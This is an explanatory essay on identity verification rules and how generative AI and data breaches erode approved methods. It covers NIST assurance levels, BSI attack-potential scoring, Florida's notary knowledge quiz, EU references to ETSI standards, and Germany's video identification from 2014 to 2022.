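# Identity Verification Rules and the Erosion of Their Methods by AI

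## Identity checks and the rules that govern them

Identity verification means checking who the other party to a transaction is. A bank does it before opening an account, a tax office before releasing a file, and a phone company before moving a number to a new SIM card. The law often requires these checks, and in many places a regulator has also approved specific methods, such as a video call with a trained agent or a comparison between a selfie and a passport photograph. Regulators approved many of these methods when imitating a living face or voice took rare skill. Generative AI, software that produces realistic images, video, speech and text on request, has made some of those imitations cheap, but the approvals remain in force. Erosion is this fall in the cost or skill needed to defeat a method while its rules stay the same. How much it matters depends on what a check is meant to establish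 and what evidence it uses.

### Three questions a check can answer

Identity proofing establishes who someone is, and an organisation usually does it once, at sign-up. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, splits the work into steps. The provider narrows the claim down to one real, unique person (resolution), checks that the documents are genuine and the details accurate (validation), and then checks that the documents belong to the applicant (verification). A forged driving licence targets validation, while a faked face targets verification and can succeed even when the licence is genuine.

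Authentication comes later and checks only whether the returning user is the person who enrolled. The provider compares what the user presents with something already tied to the account, such as a password, a phone or a recording of the customer's voice. It can do this without knowing the customer's name. Authentication does not correct mistakes made at sign-up, so if an impostor opened the account, even a flawless system will keep recognising the impostor as the customer.

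Some checks establish only that a person is there. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles of warped letters or street photographs that websites put in front of a form, are a familiar example. In practice, this question can be hard to separate from the other two. A website that records typing rhythm and mouse movement may use them to detect an automated attack or to compare them with one customer's stored profile. Temoshok and colleagues treat only the second use as identifying or authenticating anyone, although the data could be the same.

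### What the evidence consists of

Security engineers usually sort evidence of identity into knowledge (a PIN), possession (an ID card, a phone) and inherent traits (a face, a fingerprint, a way of signing). Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, uses this scheme in its guideline for rating identity checks, *Technische Richtlinie TR-03147 Vertrauensniveaubewertung von Verfahren zur Identitätsprüfung natürlicher Personen* (2018). CAPTCHAs fit none of the three categories because they rely on performing a task, which doesn't identify the person who performed it.

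Checks based on appearance and checks based on task performance share a weakness because both depend on a gap between what people and machines can produce, which developers of generative models are more or less trying to close. In a remote face check, the verifier receives only a stream of data that a face would normally produce, so anything else that produces an adequate stream will pass. Faces are also not secret, since most people have photographs of themselves online. In a puzzle check, the verifier receives only the answer and perhaps the manner of answering, so once software answers as well as people do, the answer no longer distinguishes them.

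Checks based on knowledge fail in another way. A generative model can't guess a random PIN better than chance, but the holder may write it down, reuse it or give it to a convincing caller.

An electronic ID (eID) card uses cryptography to prove that the holder has the card. Its chip contains a secret number, the private key, that never leaves it. In the simplest design, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines that number with the key and returns a signature, which the verifier checks against a matching public key that the issuing state has vouched for. Each session uses a different number, so an attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier one. A signature that is almost right still fails, and training an AI model on past signatures doesn't help it produce a new one unless someone finds a flaw in the algorithm or the chip. According to BSI, evaluators can sometimes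 establish definitively whether a given attack extracts a key from a chip, whereas for biometric checks they can usually give only a probability of failure. The agency accepts that a dedicated eID procedure can be as secure over the internet as a face-to-face check.

ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing* (2023), a joint paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, recommends chip reading as the most secure way to take data from a document, but warns that some passports have no way to prove that the chip itself is present. The state's signature on the data shows that nobody has altered it, but an attacker who has read such a passport once can replay the copy in every later check. Preventing this requires what the passport standard calls active authentication or chip authentication.

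Even a perfect cryptographic check shows only that the card is present. Someone may have stolen it, so BSI requires a second factor, such as a PIN or a matching face, at its middle and upper levels. Owners tend to notice when a card is stolen and can have it blocked, but they may not notice that someone has learned their PIN, and they cannot replace their face. Coercion and deception are harder to guard against, because a frightened or deceived owner who holds the right card and types the right PIN passes every technical test. Temoshok and colleagues require the agents who run live video sessions to be trained to spot manipulation and coercion. This is a good reason to keep a human in the process, though a trained agent will presumably miss many cases.

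### Presentation and injection attacks

Suppose Ines wants to borrow money in the name of her cousin Marta, and the lender's app requires a short video of the applicant's face. Ines could wear a mask of Marta or hold a tablet showing Marta's picture up to her phone. Either would be a presentation attack, in which a working camera films something fake. She could instead feed the app a generated video of Marta in place of the camera's footage. That would be an injection attack, which she could carry out even with the lens covered.

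The boundary between presentation and injection attacks is not quite settled. Temoshok and colleagues place injection between the point of capture and the comparison system, which makes the tablet a presentation attack, but ANSSI and BSI count filming manipulated images on a screen as injection.

A defence against one of these attacks may do little against the other. Liveness detection tests whether a face or voice comes from a living person present at the time, traditionally by looking for the edge of a mask or the flatness of a screen. Temoshok and colleagues require remote face checks to accept fewer than 7 percent of impostor presentations in standardised tests. They require other controls against injection, such as checking for virtual cameras and tampered phones, and making random requests to move during a live call. They say liveness detection also makes injection harder, because the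 injected video has to pass it too, but they consider every form of remote proofing vulnerable in some way.

BSI described a further problem with video checks in 2018. In a branch office, a criminal has to forge the card and disguise their face separately, using a printer for one and make-up for the other. Over a video link, the card and the face arrive in the same stream, and one kind of manipulation can alter both, so they may work more like one factor than two independent ones.

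### Assurance levels

A mortgage requires more certainty about a person's identity than a library card does, so public authorities grade checks by assurance level, which states how much confidence a check must give. NIST has three identity assurance levels for proofing, and separate scales for authentication and for passing an identity from one service to another. As Temoshok and colleagues describe them, the lowest level, IAL1, is meant to limit attacks that scale easily, such as automated mass enrolment, and to protect against invented identities and the use of leaked personal data. IAL2 adds evidence and stricter checks to counter targeted attacks, basic forgery and stolen documents. IAL3 is meant to stop attackers capable of advanced forgery, and requires a trained agent, a supervised session on site and at least one biometric. In July 2025, NIST completed the current revision, the first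 major one since 2017, which added controls for injection attacks and forged media.

The European Union's 2014 regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, defines the levels low, substantial and high. Because the regulation provides for mutual recognition between member states, a lenient reading of "substantial" in one country creates a problem for the others. An issuer working at level substantial may also skip the proofing by relying on an existing recognised eID of level substantial or high, but any fraud in the original check then carries over to the new credential.

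A provider reaches a NIST level largely by carrying out listed procedures, so it can still reach that level after one of them becomes easy to defeat. This leaves open how anyone would notice that the level no longer gives the confidence its name suggests. The German approach is more useful for answering that question.

### Attack potential

TR-03147 assumes that a successful attack exists, or could exist, against practically any identity check, so the existence of an attack does not by itself disqualify a method. BSI has evaluators estimate the attack potential, meaning the resources an attack needs, in five categories: time, general expertise, inside knowledge of the particular check, opportunity for access, and equipment. An attack succeeds if someone claims a false identity and the check confirms it. An attack disqualifies a method from a given level if it needs no more than the attack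 potential that the level must withstand and works either reliably or more often than the level's permitted error rate. The levels are normal, substantial and high, and BSI designed them to meet the eIDAS minimums for low, substantial and high. A whole procedure gets the rating of its weakest necessary part. Keeping the details of a check secret does not improve its rating, since evaluators must assume that the attacker will learn them.

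The points come from Common Criteria (2022), the evaluation manual of an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The scores below are for an invented case in which an attacker swaps a particular victim's face into a live video call. They follow BSI's guidance on what counts as expert skill or special equipment for video manipulation.

| Factor | Research prototype | Skilled video editor with a custom set-up | Consumer app |
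|---|---|---|---|
| Time | up to two months: 7 | up to one month: 4 | up to one day: 0 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 | layman: 0 |
| Inside knowledge | public: 0 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Opportunity | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | bespoke: 7 | specialised: 4 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 24 (high) | 15 (moderate) | 4 (basic) |
| Best level the method can still hold | substantial | normal | none |

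The video call is the same in all three columns. Only the attacker's tools have changed, and as a result the method has gone from meeting the middle level to meeting none. Common Criteria allows for this in general terms. It notes that the usual link between expertise and equipment no longer holds once someone creates an easy attack tool and distributes it freely.

Common Criteria describes its scoring values as not mathematically proven and open to adjustment, and two competent evaluators could easily differ by the few points that separate one band from the next. The total score also leaves out scale. BSI suspects that building a video attack is the main hurdle and that repeating it takes little effort, so it leaves scalability to a separate risk analysis. That seems a large omission, since easy repetition is much of what software adds to fraud. Under TR-03147, a past check normally keeps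 the level it had on the day, even if an attack later becomes easier, unless it emerges that the easier attack was already in circulation at the time.

### Three ways to write the rule

A rating changes nothing by itself if the law still approves the method, and whether it does depends on how the drafters wrote the rule. A prescriptive rule names the method or the steps. An invented example is "The bank shall identify the customer in a live video call, during which the customer shall tilt an identity card until its hologram is visible." German financial regulators wrote rules of this sort for video identification. Such a rule is easy to follow and inspect. But its drafters in effect scored the attacks only once, when they wrote it, and a bank that follows the steps complies no matter how many impostors get through.

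An outcome-based rule sets the required result and leaves the method open: "The bank shall use a method of identification that accepts no more than one in a thousand impostors who use the attacks current at the time." As attacks improve, a bank can fall out of compliance without any change to the rule, provided that somebody tests the method against realistic attacks. A management-based rule requires the firm to run its own risk process: "The bank shall assess every year how impostors could defeat its identity checks, record its findings and correct the weaknesses." A diligent firm can identify new attacks quickly this way, but a careless one may produce little more than orderly paperwork, and an inspector may struggle to tell the two apart.

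Actual rules combine prescribed methods, required outcomes and duties to manage risk. Temoshok and colleagues prescribe confirmation codes of at least six digits, valid for ten minutes when the provider sends them by phone. They require that face-matching software wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons. They also require providers to evaluate the risks of each proofing option they offer and to add fraud controls where appropriate. An outcome-based rule can still erode if it measures the wrong outcome. The face-matching rule limits how often the software confuses one person with another, so a provider could keep meeting it even as generated video of the right face became easier to inject.

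## How a verification method becomes fixed in a rule

Regulators often approve a particular method because firms want to know what will count. Trust service providers are the companies that issue the certificates behind legally recognised electronic signatures. Until 2021, European standards required them to check identity through physical presence or "means which provide equivalent assurance as physical presence". A task force at ETSI, the European body that writes these standards, objected that they set no minimum quality for the identity document and no level of competence for the person inspecting it, so equivalence came down to subjective judgement (Lacroix, 2020, *STF 588 identity proofing*). A provider that wanted to replace an office visit with a video session had to guess what its auditor would accept.

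The task force replaced the guesswork with detailed requirements. According to Armata (2022), people who worked every day in trust services, identity proofing and auditing reached consensus on definitions and procedures. Their work led to the ETSI specification *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2021), better known as TS 119 461. This process is hard to fault, although the practitioners were partly writing rules for their own trade, and problems with lists of requirements tend to appear later.

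### From approval to lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a method stays approved or in use because the rule, and the investment made under it, favour that method. It often starts when a list becomes a safe harbour, which means that following a listed method counts as compliance. An EU regulation on trust services, published on EUR-Lex, has a mild version of this in its recitals. Supervisors should presume that a provider complies if it follows the regulation's annex, but the provider may still rely on other practices. In practice, a provider that departs from the annex loses the presumption and has to persuade a supervisor who may never have seen its method.

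Firms then spend money on what is on the list. Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* describes how one software company had its customer sign-up product certified against version 2.1.1 of TS 119 461. Such a certificate is valuable because customers and auditors recognise the version number. *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines*, a submission to the European Banking Authority (EBA), urged closer alignment with TS 119 461, partly for commercial reasons. Providers could sell one uniform service across sectors, and a check done for a bank account could also support an electronic signature. This would save customers some repetition, but more firms would have to change something whenever the list changes.

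Legal risk can then keep a poor method in use even when a better one is available and affordable. Suppose a better identity check would prevent €1 million of fraud a year at a bank and cost €300,000 a year to run. The bank bears 40 percent of the fraud, and its customers and other firms bear the rest. Its lawyers estimate that defending an unlisted method would cost another €200,000 a year in extra audits and possible penalties. The bank would gain €400,000 and pay €500,000, so it keeps the old check, although everyone together would be €700,000 better off before the legal costs. More generally, the bank switches only if

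*s* × *F* > *C* + *R*

where *F* is the fraud prevented, *s* is the bank's share of it, *C* is the cost of switching and *R* is the added legal exposure. These numbers are invented, but they show what a regulator can change. Listing the better method removes most of *R*, and making the bank liable for more of the fraud raises *s*.

Changing the list takes time. Before adopting its 2025 regulation on identity checks by trust service providers, the European Commission consulted the EU's data protection supervisor and obtained a committee's opinion. It then gave providers two years to prepare. Firms that have invested in the old method have a reason to argue for delay at each stage, but there is little public evidence of vendors fighting to keep an eroded identity check. The best-documented resistance came from public agencies that used the check themselves, and sunk cost was only part of their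 reason.

### Knowledge quizzes after the data breaches

Knowledge-based verification requires applicants to answer questions about their own past. A credit agency draws the questions from the applicant's file, perhaps about a former address or an old loan, on the assumption that only the right person will know the answers. The method failed without AI because criminals stole the kind of data that the questions rely on, including in the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, and anyone holding the data could look up the answers. Banks can't replace a customer's past addresses after a theft as they would a stolen card.

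NIST's 2017 guidelines in effect barred federal agencies from using the quizzes for sensitive applications. *Data Protection* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, examined six agencies with large public websites and found that four still relied on the quizzes. The tax service and the General Services Administration had dropped them. Veterans Affairs still used them for some people, while the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service intended to reduce or end their use but had no specific plans. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance, had no plans to stop.

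Officials gave understandable reasons for keeping the quizzes. Alternatives were expensive, and checks that depended on a mobile phone excluded applicants without a suitable one. The health department rejected GAO's recommendation to plan for an end to the quizzes because it did not think the alternatives were feasible for the people it served. Most of the agencies told GAO that the available technology did not let them follow NIST's guidance. NIST had not compared or recommended any replacements, and its officials thought the guidance was already comprehensive.

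GAO attributed the delay to cost, practical difficulty and a lack of direction, and cited no law requiring the agencies to keep the quiz. In the inequality above, *C* was high even where *R* was low. Withdrawing approval may therefore not end a method's use, particularly at an agency that cannot turn away applicants without a phone.

GAO now lists all six of its recommendations as closed and implemented, but that does not establish that every agency has stopped using the quizzes. For Medicare, Social Security and Veterans Affairs, implementation meant producing a plan, with milestones, to move away from them. The health department supplied its plan in October 2023, more than six years after NIST's guidance. The Postal Service went further and introduced an alternative to the quizzes for Informed Delivery, one of its online services.

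In July 2025, Temoshok and colleagues made the prohibition explicit and general by stating that providers "SHALL NOT" use knowledge-based verification or authentication for identity verification. The guidelines had gone eight years without a major revision, although NIST made a smaller update in 2020. NIST says the revision took almost four years and included foundational research, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 individual comments, so about half of the eight years passed before it began. The wait probably did little harm for the quizzes, because the 2017 edition had already moved away from them. It mattered more for remote face checks, because NIST's new controls for injection attacks and forged media arrived only with this revision.

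### Numbers in a statute

Lawmakers and regulators kept writing the quiz into their rules after NIST had turned against it. In 2019, the year of GAO's report, Florida passed a law allowing notaries to work over a video link. Notaries confirm the identity of people signing documents such as property deeds, wills and powers of attorney, so an impostor who gets past one could do serious damage. An online notary who doesn't personally know the signer must see a government-issued identity document, run an automated analysis of it and put the signer through identity proofing.

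The current text of section 117.295(3), in the Florida Senate's *Notaries Public* (2026), requires that the signer be asked at least five questions, each with at least five possible answers. The questions must be drawn from public and proprietary data held by a third party. The signer has two minutes to answer all of them and must get at least 80 percent right. A signer who fails may have one more attempt, which may repeat no more than three of the earlier questions.

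These parameters work well against guessing. The table gives an impostor's chance of passing a quiz with exactly five questions, each with five answer choices, if they guess at random whenever they don't know the answer. The last column assumes they know the same number of answers on the second attempt.

| Answers already known | Chance on one attempt | Chance within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
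| 1 | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 36% | 59% |
| 4 or 5 | 100% | 100% |

Someone guessing at random almost always fails the quiz, but someone who has bought the victim's file and knows three of the answers will probably pass. The time limit allows 24 seconds a question, which hampers an impostor who has to search for answers during the session but not one who has the file open. The impostor also needs an identity document that passes the other checks. But the strength of the quiz itself depends mostly on how much personal data has leaked, and none of the numbers in the statute measures that.

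The numbers have not changed since the Florida Senate published the 2020 code. They apply until Florida's Department of State adopts rules that are "equally or more protective". This is sensible because it lets officials strengthen the check without going back to the legislature, but writing such rules is optional and has no deadline. The National Notary Association's *Florida* reference page lists a chapter of administrative rules on remote online notarisation, so the department has used its rule-making power in this field. NotaryCam, a company that runs these sessions, still describes five questions, 80 percent and two minutes as the statutory minimum, and ends the session if the signer fails.

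Florida's law also shows how legal risk favours the listed method. It permits "another method of identity proofing that conforms to the standards of this chapter", but the chapter's minimum standards describe only the quiz, so the standards for any alternative would have to come from the department. Although departing from the procedure does not invalidate the document, the other side in a later dispute may use the departure as evidence of a violation or as an indication of possible fraud or impersonation. A notary who replaces the quiz with a cryptographic check of the signer's passport chip may therefore have a harder time defending that choice than one who runs the quiz and accepts an impostor who has bought the right data, even though the passport check is probably better. Florida does not promise immunity to a notary who uses the quiz, so the listed method is not a full safe harbour.

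The same section has a true safe harbour for a different requirement, that providers use tamper-evident technology for electronic records. Any technology that makes later changes evident satisfies that requirement. The legislature described the result and left the method open, whereas for identity proofing it specified the number of questions.

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US rules on children's privacy online, codified the quiz as an approved method. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), published that April, changed how a website may verify that a parent has consented to the collection of a child's data. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) lists knowledge-based authentication among the approved methods, along with matching a parent's webcam image to an official identity document. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives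 23 June 2025 as the rule's effective date and 22 April 2026 as the deadline for complying with most of it. NIST's general prohibition came in July 2025, after the rule took effect but before that deadline.

NIST writes its guidelines for federal agencies, so there is no legal contradiction. A child posing as a parent is less capable than a professional fraudster, but the child lives in the parent's house and may well know what street the parent used to live on. According to Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*, the FTC requires enough questions and answers to make a correct guess unlikely. Like Florida's version, this requirement limits guessing but does not address answers the person already knows.

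### References to a dated standard

Statutes are only one way to fix a method. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, addressed video identification in a circular. European banking rules list accepted biometrics, and accessibility law makes special provision for CAPTCHAs. Drafters can also leave technical details out of the law and refer to a standard that someone else maintains.

The effect then depends on whether the reference has a date or version number. Under the convention in ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), a reference with either one means only that version, while a reference with neither means the latest version, including any amendments. Lawyers call these static and dynamic references.

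US rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs contain an extreme example of a static reference. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010) relied on a draft that NIST had circulated in December 2008 for identity proofing. *Incorporation by reference*, in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, still listed that draft on 11 June 2026. The same list cites the 2002 edition of a cryptographic standard for some sections and the 2008 edition for others. By then NIST had replaced the draft four times, with the finished edition and a limited update, both recorded in its *Change Log*, and with new editions in 2017 and 2025. Providers may well do more than the draft requires, but the legal minimum has not changed with NIST's guidelines.

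The EU's reference is much more recent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) covers identity checks on people who receive qualified certificates (the kind behind the EU's strongest electronic signatures) or qualified electronic attestations of personal attributes. It cites version 2.1.1 of TS 119 461, a standard that ETSI wrote with such a citation in mind. ETSI published that version in February 2025, and the regulation applies thirty months later, from 19 August 2027. The regulation's annex provides that the standard applies, with some changes, and there is no presumption of compliance like the one described earlier.

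One of those changes tied the law to a version of a standard that was out of date nineteen months before the law applied. TS 119 461 relies on EN 319 401, a more general ETSI standard for running a trust service. ETSI had cited it without a date, but the Commission specified version 3.1.1, from June 2024. EVS's *General Policy Requirements for Trust Service Providers* (2026), a catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, lists version 3.2.1 as valid from 15 January 2026, and the Lietuvos standartizacijos departamentas' *General Policy Requirements for Trust Service Providers* (2026), the Lithuanian entry, also dates it to that month. The practical difference may be small, since EN 319 401 covers general management and not the detection of fake faces. The Commission left ETSI's references to standards for testing presentation and injection attacks undated, so under ETSI's convention they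 can still follow newer versions.

A dynamic reference, which always means the latest version of a standard, would keep the rule from going out of date in this way. But it would also let the people who write the standard change a firm's legal duties without a vote or a public consultation by the regulator. For TS 119 461, those people included practitioners from the industry it governs. A new version could also be weaker than the old one, or put a compliant firm in breach on the day it comes out. A dated text lets a court, an auditor and a provider in another country work from the same words. For identity checks, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the dated reference and require somebody to reconsider it on a schedule. The Commission kept the dated reference but set no schedule. Recital 4 of the regulation provides only that it "should review and update" the text if necessary.

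According to *ETSI TS 119 461*, a page by Innovatrics, which sells identity-checking software, ETSI had a successor to TS 119 461 in draft in July 2026, called EN 319 461. Even after ETSI publishes the new standard, the regulation's reference to version 2.1.1 of the old one will stay in force until the Commission amends the regulation.

A rule can require repeated testing even if its text stays the same. Under the European Commission's annex, an accredited laboratory or a national authority must test certain checks on physical identity documents by 19 August 2027 and every two years after that. Providers of fully automated checks must also set targets for false acceptances and false rejections, based on a risk analysis and current information about threats. According to Innovatrics, TS 119 461 itself similarly requires an accredited laboratory to test defences against injection attacks by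 the end of 2026 and at least every two years afterwards. These requirements make the European rule much less likely to become outdated than Florida's quiz, provided that the laboratories use new attacks in each round.

### Is a list worth having?

Prescriptive lists are easiest to defend when the people who must follow them can't assess a method themselves. An online notary in Florida must have a $25,000 bond and insurance, but is unlikely to be able to test verification methods. If a rule only required a method that resists current attacks, most notaries would presumably buy whatever a salesperson recommended. A large bank can hire specialists to argue with its supervisor about whether methods are equivalent, so a rule without a list may favour large banks.

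Lists also make supervision easy. An inspector can count questions and check a time limit without knowing anything about stolen data. Florida's officials have even less to do, because providers certify themselves and each certification lasts a year. But a provider can truthfully renew its certification every year while the quiz stops fewer and fewer impostors.

Equal treatment is one argument for common standards in the EU. People in one member state have to rely on certificates issued in another, and the Commission gave this need for equivalent checks as a reason for choosing common standards. Lacroix's complaint about "equivalent assurance" supports this argument, since a vague rule had left each auditor to decide what it meant. A list can also lead firms to improve their security. A provider that would not otherwise have paid for laboratory tests against injected video may do so if its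 certificate depends on them.

All these benefits are greatest when the list is new. As a listed method erodes, a firm can still be certain that it complies, but compliance is weaker evidence of who its customer is. Small firms suffer most because they are the least able to notice the erosion. A one-off saving on supervision also looks less attractive if fraud grows every year afterwards. It is hard to say when the harm exceeds the benefits, because neither Florida's self-certification nor GAO's review measured how many impostors passed the quizzes.

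GAO's findings are a good reason for caution about abolishing lists of accepted methods. The agencies that kept the quizzes had been clearly told that the method was no longer acceptable, but they had no official guidance on what would work instead for applicants without a suitable phone. GAO asked NIST for more specific advice on alternatives, and NIST has since supplied it. A regulator that removes a method from its list probably needs to name a substitute at the same time and check that the people who used the old method can use the new one.

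## Remote video identification in Germany, 2014 to 2027

When German officials approved video identification in 2014, the country already had an alternative, unlike American agencies when NIST turned against the quizzes. Since 2010, the national identity card had carried a chip that could prove its holder's identity online, but hardly anyone used it. A bank could also send a new customer in another city to a post office with their papers, but that might take days. A video call took minutes and needed only a camera and the printed surface of the card.

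### When a video call counts as a meeting

Germany's Money Laundering Act required extra checks on customers whom a firm had not met in person. In March 2014 the financial regulator, BaFin, published a finance ministry interpretation that exempted customers identified by video call from those checks. BaFin's *Circular 3/2017 (GW)* (2017), which replaced the 2014 rules, repeats the reasoning that the customer and the employee are "face to face" because they can see and hear each other, even though they are in different places. According to *Germany*, a note by the law firm CMS, the interpretation let firms apply the general rules for customers who appear in person.

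Two people on a video call can perceive each other, but the interpretation did not address whether the employee can tell a genuine card from a picture of one. *Praktischer Angriff auf Video-Ident* (Tschirsich, 2022), a report for the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), quotes an objection that Germany's data protection commissioner made in June 2015. The commissioner wrote that nobody could clearly recognise holograms as genuine over video, and that the method in fact broke the Money Laundering Act. By then, two German companies, IDnow and WebID, had already applied for patents in 2013, and Deutsche Post had been offering video identification since May 2015.

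BaFin tried to tighten the rules on 10 June 2016 with Circular 4/2016, which limited video identification to banks and required every customer to make a reference transfer, a payment meant to help confirm their identity. According to Kreditwesen, a German banking journal, BaFin also wanted firms to look at customers' social media. Firms across the industry called the requirements impractical, and payment companies stood to lose the method. BaFin suspended the circular on 11 July (CMS, *BaFin updates information regarding the transition period for new video identification procedures*) and returned to the 2014 rules.

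BaFin's stated reason was that firms needed more time to adjust. PayTechLaw's *BaFin pulls back on plans to modify administrative practices on video identification* doubted that this was the only reason, because BaFin could have written a transition period into the circular. It also thought several of the circular's points were open to legal challenge and expected a complete overhaul.

The reference transfer's one advantage was that it did not depend on the video. If the payment had to come from an existing account in the customer's name, another bank had presumably checked that customer already, and image editing could not fake the payment. But this requirement would have excluded people opening their first account, and an impostor who had already opened one false account could have used it to open another.

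BaFin overhauled the rules in April 2017 with Circular 3/2017. The circular dropped the transfer and the social media check and opened video identification to every firm BaFin supervised, but it specified the call in much more detail. *New regulations for video identification*, an article from BaFin's annual report, described the result as a balance between customers' wish for a seamless procedure and the police's need for reliable identification.

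### Inside a compliant call

Suppose Ines wants to open an account in the name of her cousin Marta, this time with a German bank that follows the circular. She reaches a trained employee in a room with restricted access. The system must assign calls unpredictably, so that she can't arrange to be connected to an accomplice. She consents to the recording, and the checks begin. BaFin explained the purpose of only some of them, so some of the purposes in the last column of the table are inferences.

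| Step | What BaFin required | What a forger supposedly could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Live call | Encrypted video in real time, without interruption | Prepare a recording that fits an unpredictable conversation |
| Security features | At least three, chosen at random from different categories, all visible in white light | Reproduce holograms, windows and colour-changing ink well enough for a camera |
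| Tilting | The customer tilts the card and makes other movements on request | Make a copy that changes correctly with the angle |
| Finger over the card | The customer covers a spot that the system picks at random, and the employee enlarges stills to look for flaws at the edges | Keep a digital overlay intact around a moving finger |
| Hand across the face | The customer passes a hand in front of their face | Keep a false face intact behind the hand |
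| Data check | Software recalculates the check digits and compares the machine-readable lines with the printed text | Change a name or date consistently everywhere |
| Questions | The employee varies the order or type of questions and judges whether the answers are plausible | Talk convincingly as someone else |
| One-time code | The employee sends a code by text message or email, and the customer enters it online | Finish the session without the phone or mailbox |

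A video check in white light excludes many of the features that protect a modern identity card. A clerk in a branch can put the card under an ultraviolet lamp and feel the raised lettering, while an employee on a video call sees only what the camera shows under ordinary lighting. BaFin's list of usable features also included microlettering and guilloches, the fine interlaced lines found on banknotes, but Tschirsich counts both among the details too fine to recognise in the video.

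The finger check was the most sophisticated step. BaFin gave it only as an example of a suitable measure, but according to Tschirsich, every procedure that meets BaFin's requirements includes it. The check makes sense only if the drafters already expected someone to edit the picture of the card during the call. They were relying on the editing to show at the edges of the finger.

The code was a weak safeguard because it showed only that the person on the call could read messages sent to a certain phone or mailbox. New customers usually supply those contact details themselves, so Ines could give her own. The questions were also meant to catch genuine customers who were being pressured or deceived. BaFin expected employees to establish "beyond doubt" that the caller wanted the product of their own free will, which is hard to do on a short call with a stranger.

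Apart from the code, all of this evidence reached the employee through a camera that the applicant controlled, so the rule depended on how good live video editing was at the time. BaFin seems to have understood this, because its circular required an evaluation of the procedure "where a reason for such evaluation exists (e.g. knowledge of security incidents)" and in any event "at the latest three years after entry into force". The evaluation had to consider whether the requirements were still adequate given technological advances, and its result would be binding.

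The circular took effect on 15 June 2017, so the review was due by 15 June 2020. BaFin did not specify who would carry it out, whether anyone would test real calls, or what would happen to the approval if the deadline passed without a result.

### The BSI study

Vito, a study that BSI had commissioned from the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences, cast doubt on the drafters' assumption almost immediately. The researchers held a simple colour print of an identity card up to the camera and used software to add computer-generated holograms to the picture. According to Tschirsich, they used standard components. He cites a BSI conference presentation on the attack dated 17 May 2017, about five weeks after BaFin issued the circular and four weeks before it took effect.

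To defeat the finger check in a later version, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise which parts of the card a finger was covering. The software could then draw its holograms only on the uncovered parts. The network was a form of AI, but it classified pixels and did not generate a face or a document.

BSI, which had sat in the working group for the circular, concluded in 2018 that optical security features cannot be digitised securely and that video identification did not withstand even a moderate attack potential, which ruled out the level "substantial". The finding rested on a laboratory attack by specialists, so defenders of the method could reasonably ask whether criminals were doing the same.

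### Waiting for an incident

In February 2019 a Sunday newspaper reported that BSI was advising against video identification, and members of parliament from the liberal FDP sent the government a list of questions. The government's reply, *Video-Ident-Verfahren bei Finanzdienstleistungen* (Bundesregierung, 2019), is the clearest official statement of why the approval stayed in force.

The government knew about the follow-up study, "Vito 2". But firms, prosecutors and the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which collects reports of suspected money laundering, had not told it of any case in which someone manipulated the video stream to pass as another person. BaFin had inspected accounts opened by video and found no manipulation either. In the known frauds, the call had worked properly but the victim had been deceived about its purpose. The government rightly considered this a risk with any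 method of identification. It added that BSI had only answered a press enquiry and had never issued a formal warning under its governing law.

Later in the same document, the government stated that it had no figures on attempted fraud, because neither the companies running the calls nor the firms using them reported attempts to it. It also did not count the calls, but knew from the industry that there were several million a year. It had no comparable fraud figures for identification in a branch or post office.

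The absence of known incidents was therefore weak evidence. Suppose one call in 10,000 involved a manipulated card. Three million calls a year would produce 300 false identities. An inspector who reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen recordings would have just under a 10 percent chance of including at least one of the manipulated calls, and would still have to notice something that the trained employee had missed. These numbers are invented, but the real rate could have been well above zero without anyone in government hearing about it.

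Warning signs also came from the financial system. Tschirsich quotes the FIU's annual reports for 2018 and 2019, which describe clusters of accounts opened fraudulently at German internet banks that let customers identify themselves remotely, for example by video. Neither report attributes the fraud to edited video, so neither contradicts the government's answer. The 2020 report went further and described video identification as having considerable potential for abuse.

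BSI considered what resources an attack would need, while the government wanted to see an attack used in a real fraud. The government's test has the advantage that a popular service isn't abandoned over a laboratory result, but it only works if somebody would notice the fraud and report it.

According to the Bundesregierung, anti-money-laundering rules classed an identification method as either suitable or unsuitable, without the levels used for electronic IDs. BSI's finding that video identification fell short of "substantial" therefore had no automatic consequence. BaFin would have had to create a lower level before it could restrict the method to small accounts.

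Meanwhile, other authorities adopted the method. The federal network agency recognised video identification for qualified electronic signatures in 2018 and issued a new order covering automated checks in April 2021. It took both steps in agreement with BSI, which suggests that BSI's advice was not always ignored. The agency running Germany's digital health network, gematik, allowed fully automated video checks for insured patients, although BSI considered the method unsuitable for health data. By 2022, 29 of the 30 largest public health insurers offered video identification for access to electronic patient records.

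### The late evaluation

The government had announced that BaFin would carry out the required evaluation in 2020. BaFin published its result in the first half of 2022, almost two years after the circular's deadline. Tschirsich, who quotes the notice, dates it to 9 May in his bibliography and to June in his timeline. BaFin decided that video identification would continue "als Brückentechnologie" (as a bridging technology) until something better replaced it, using the same word the government had used in 2019.

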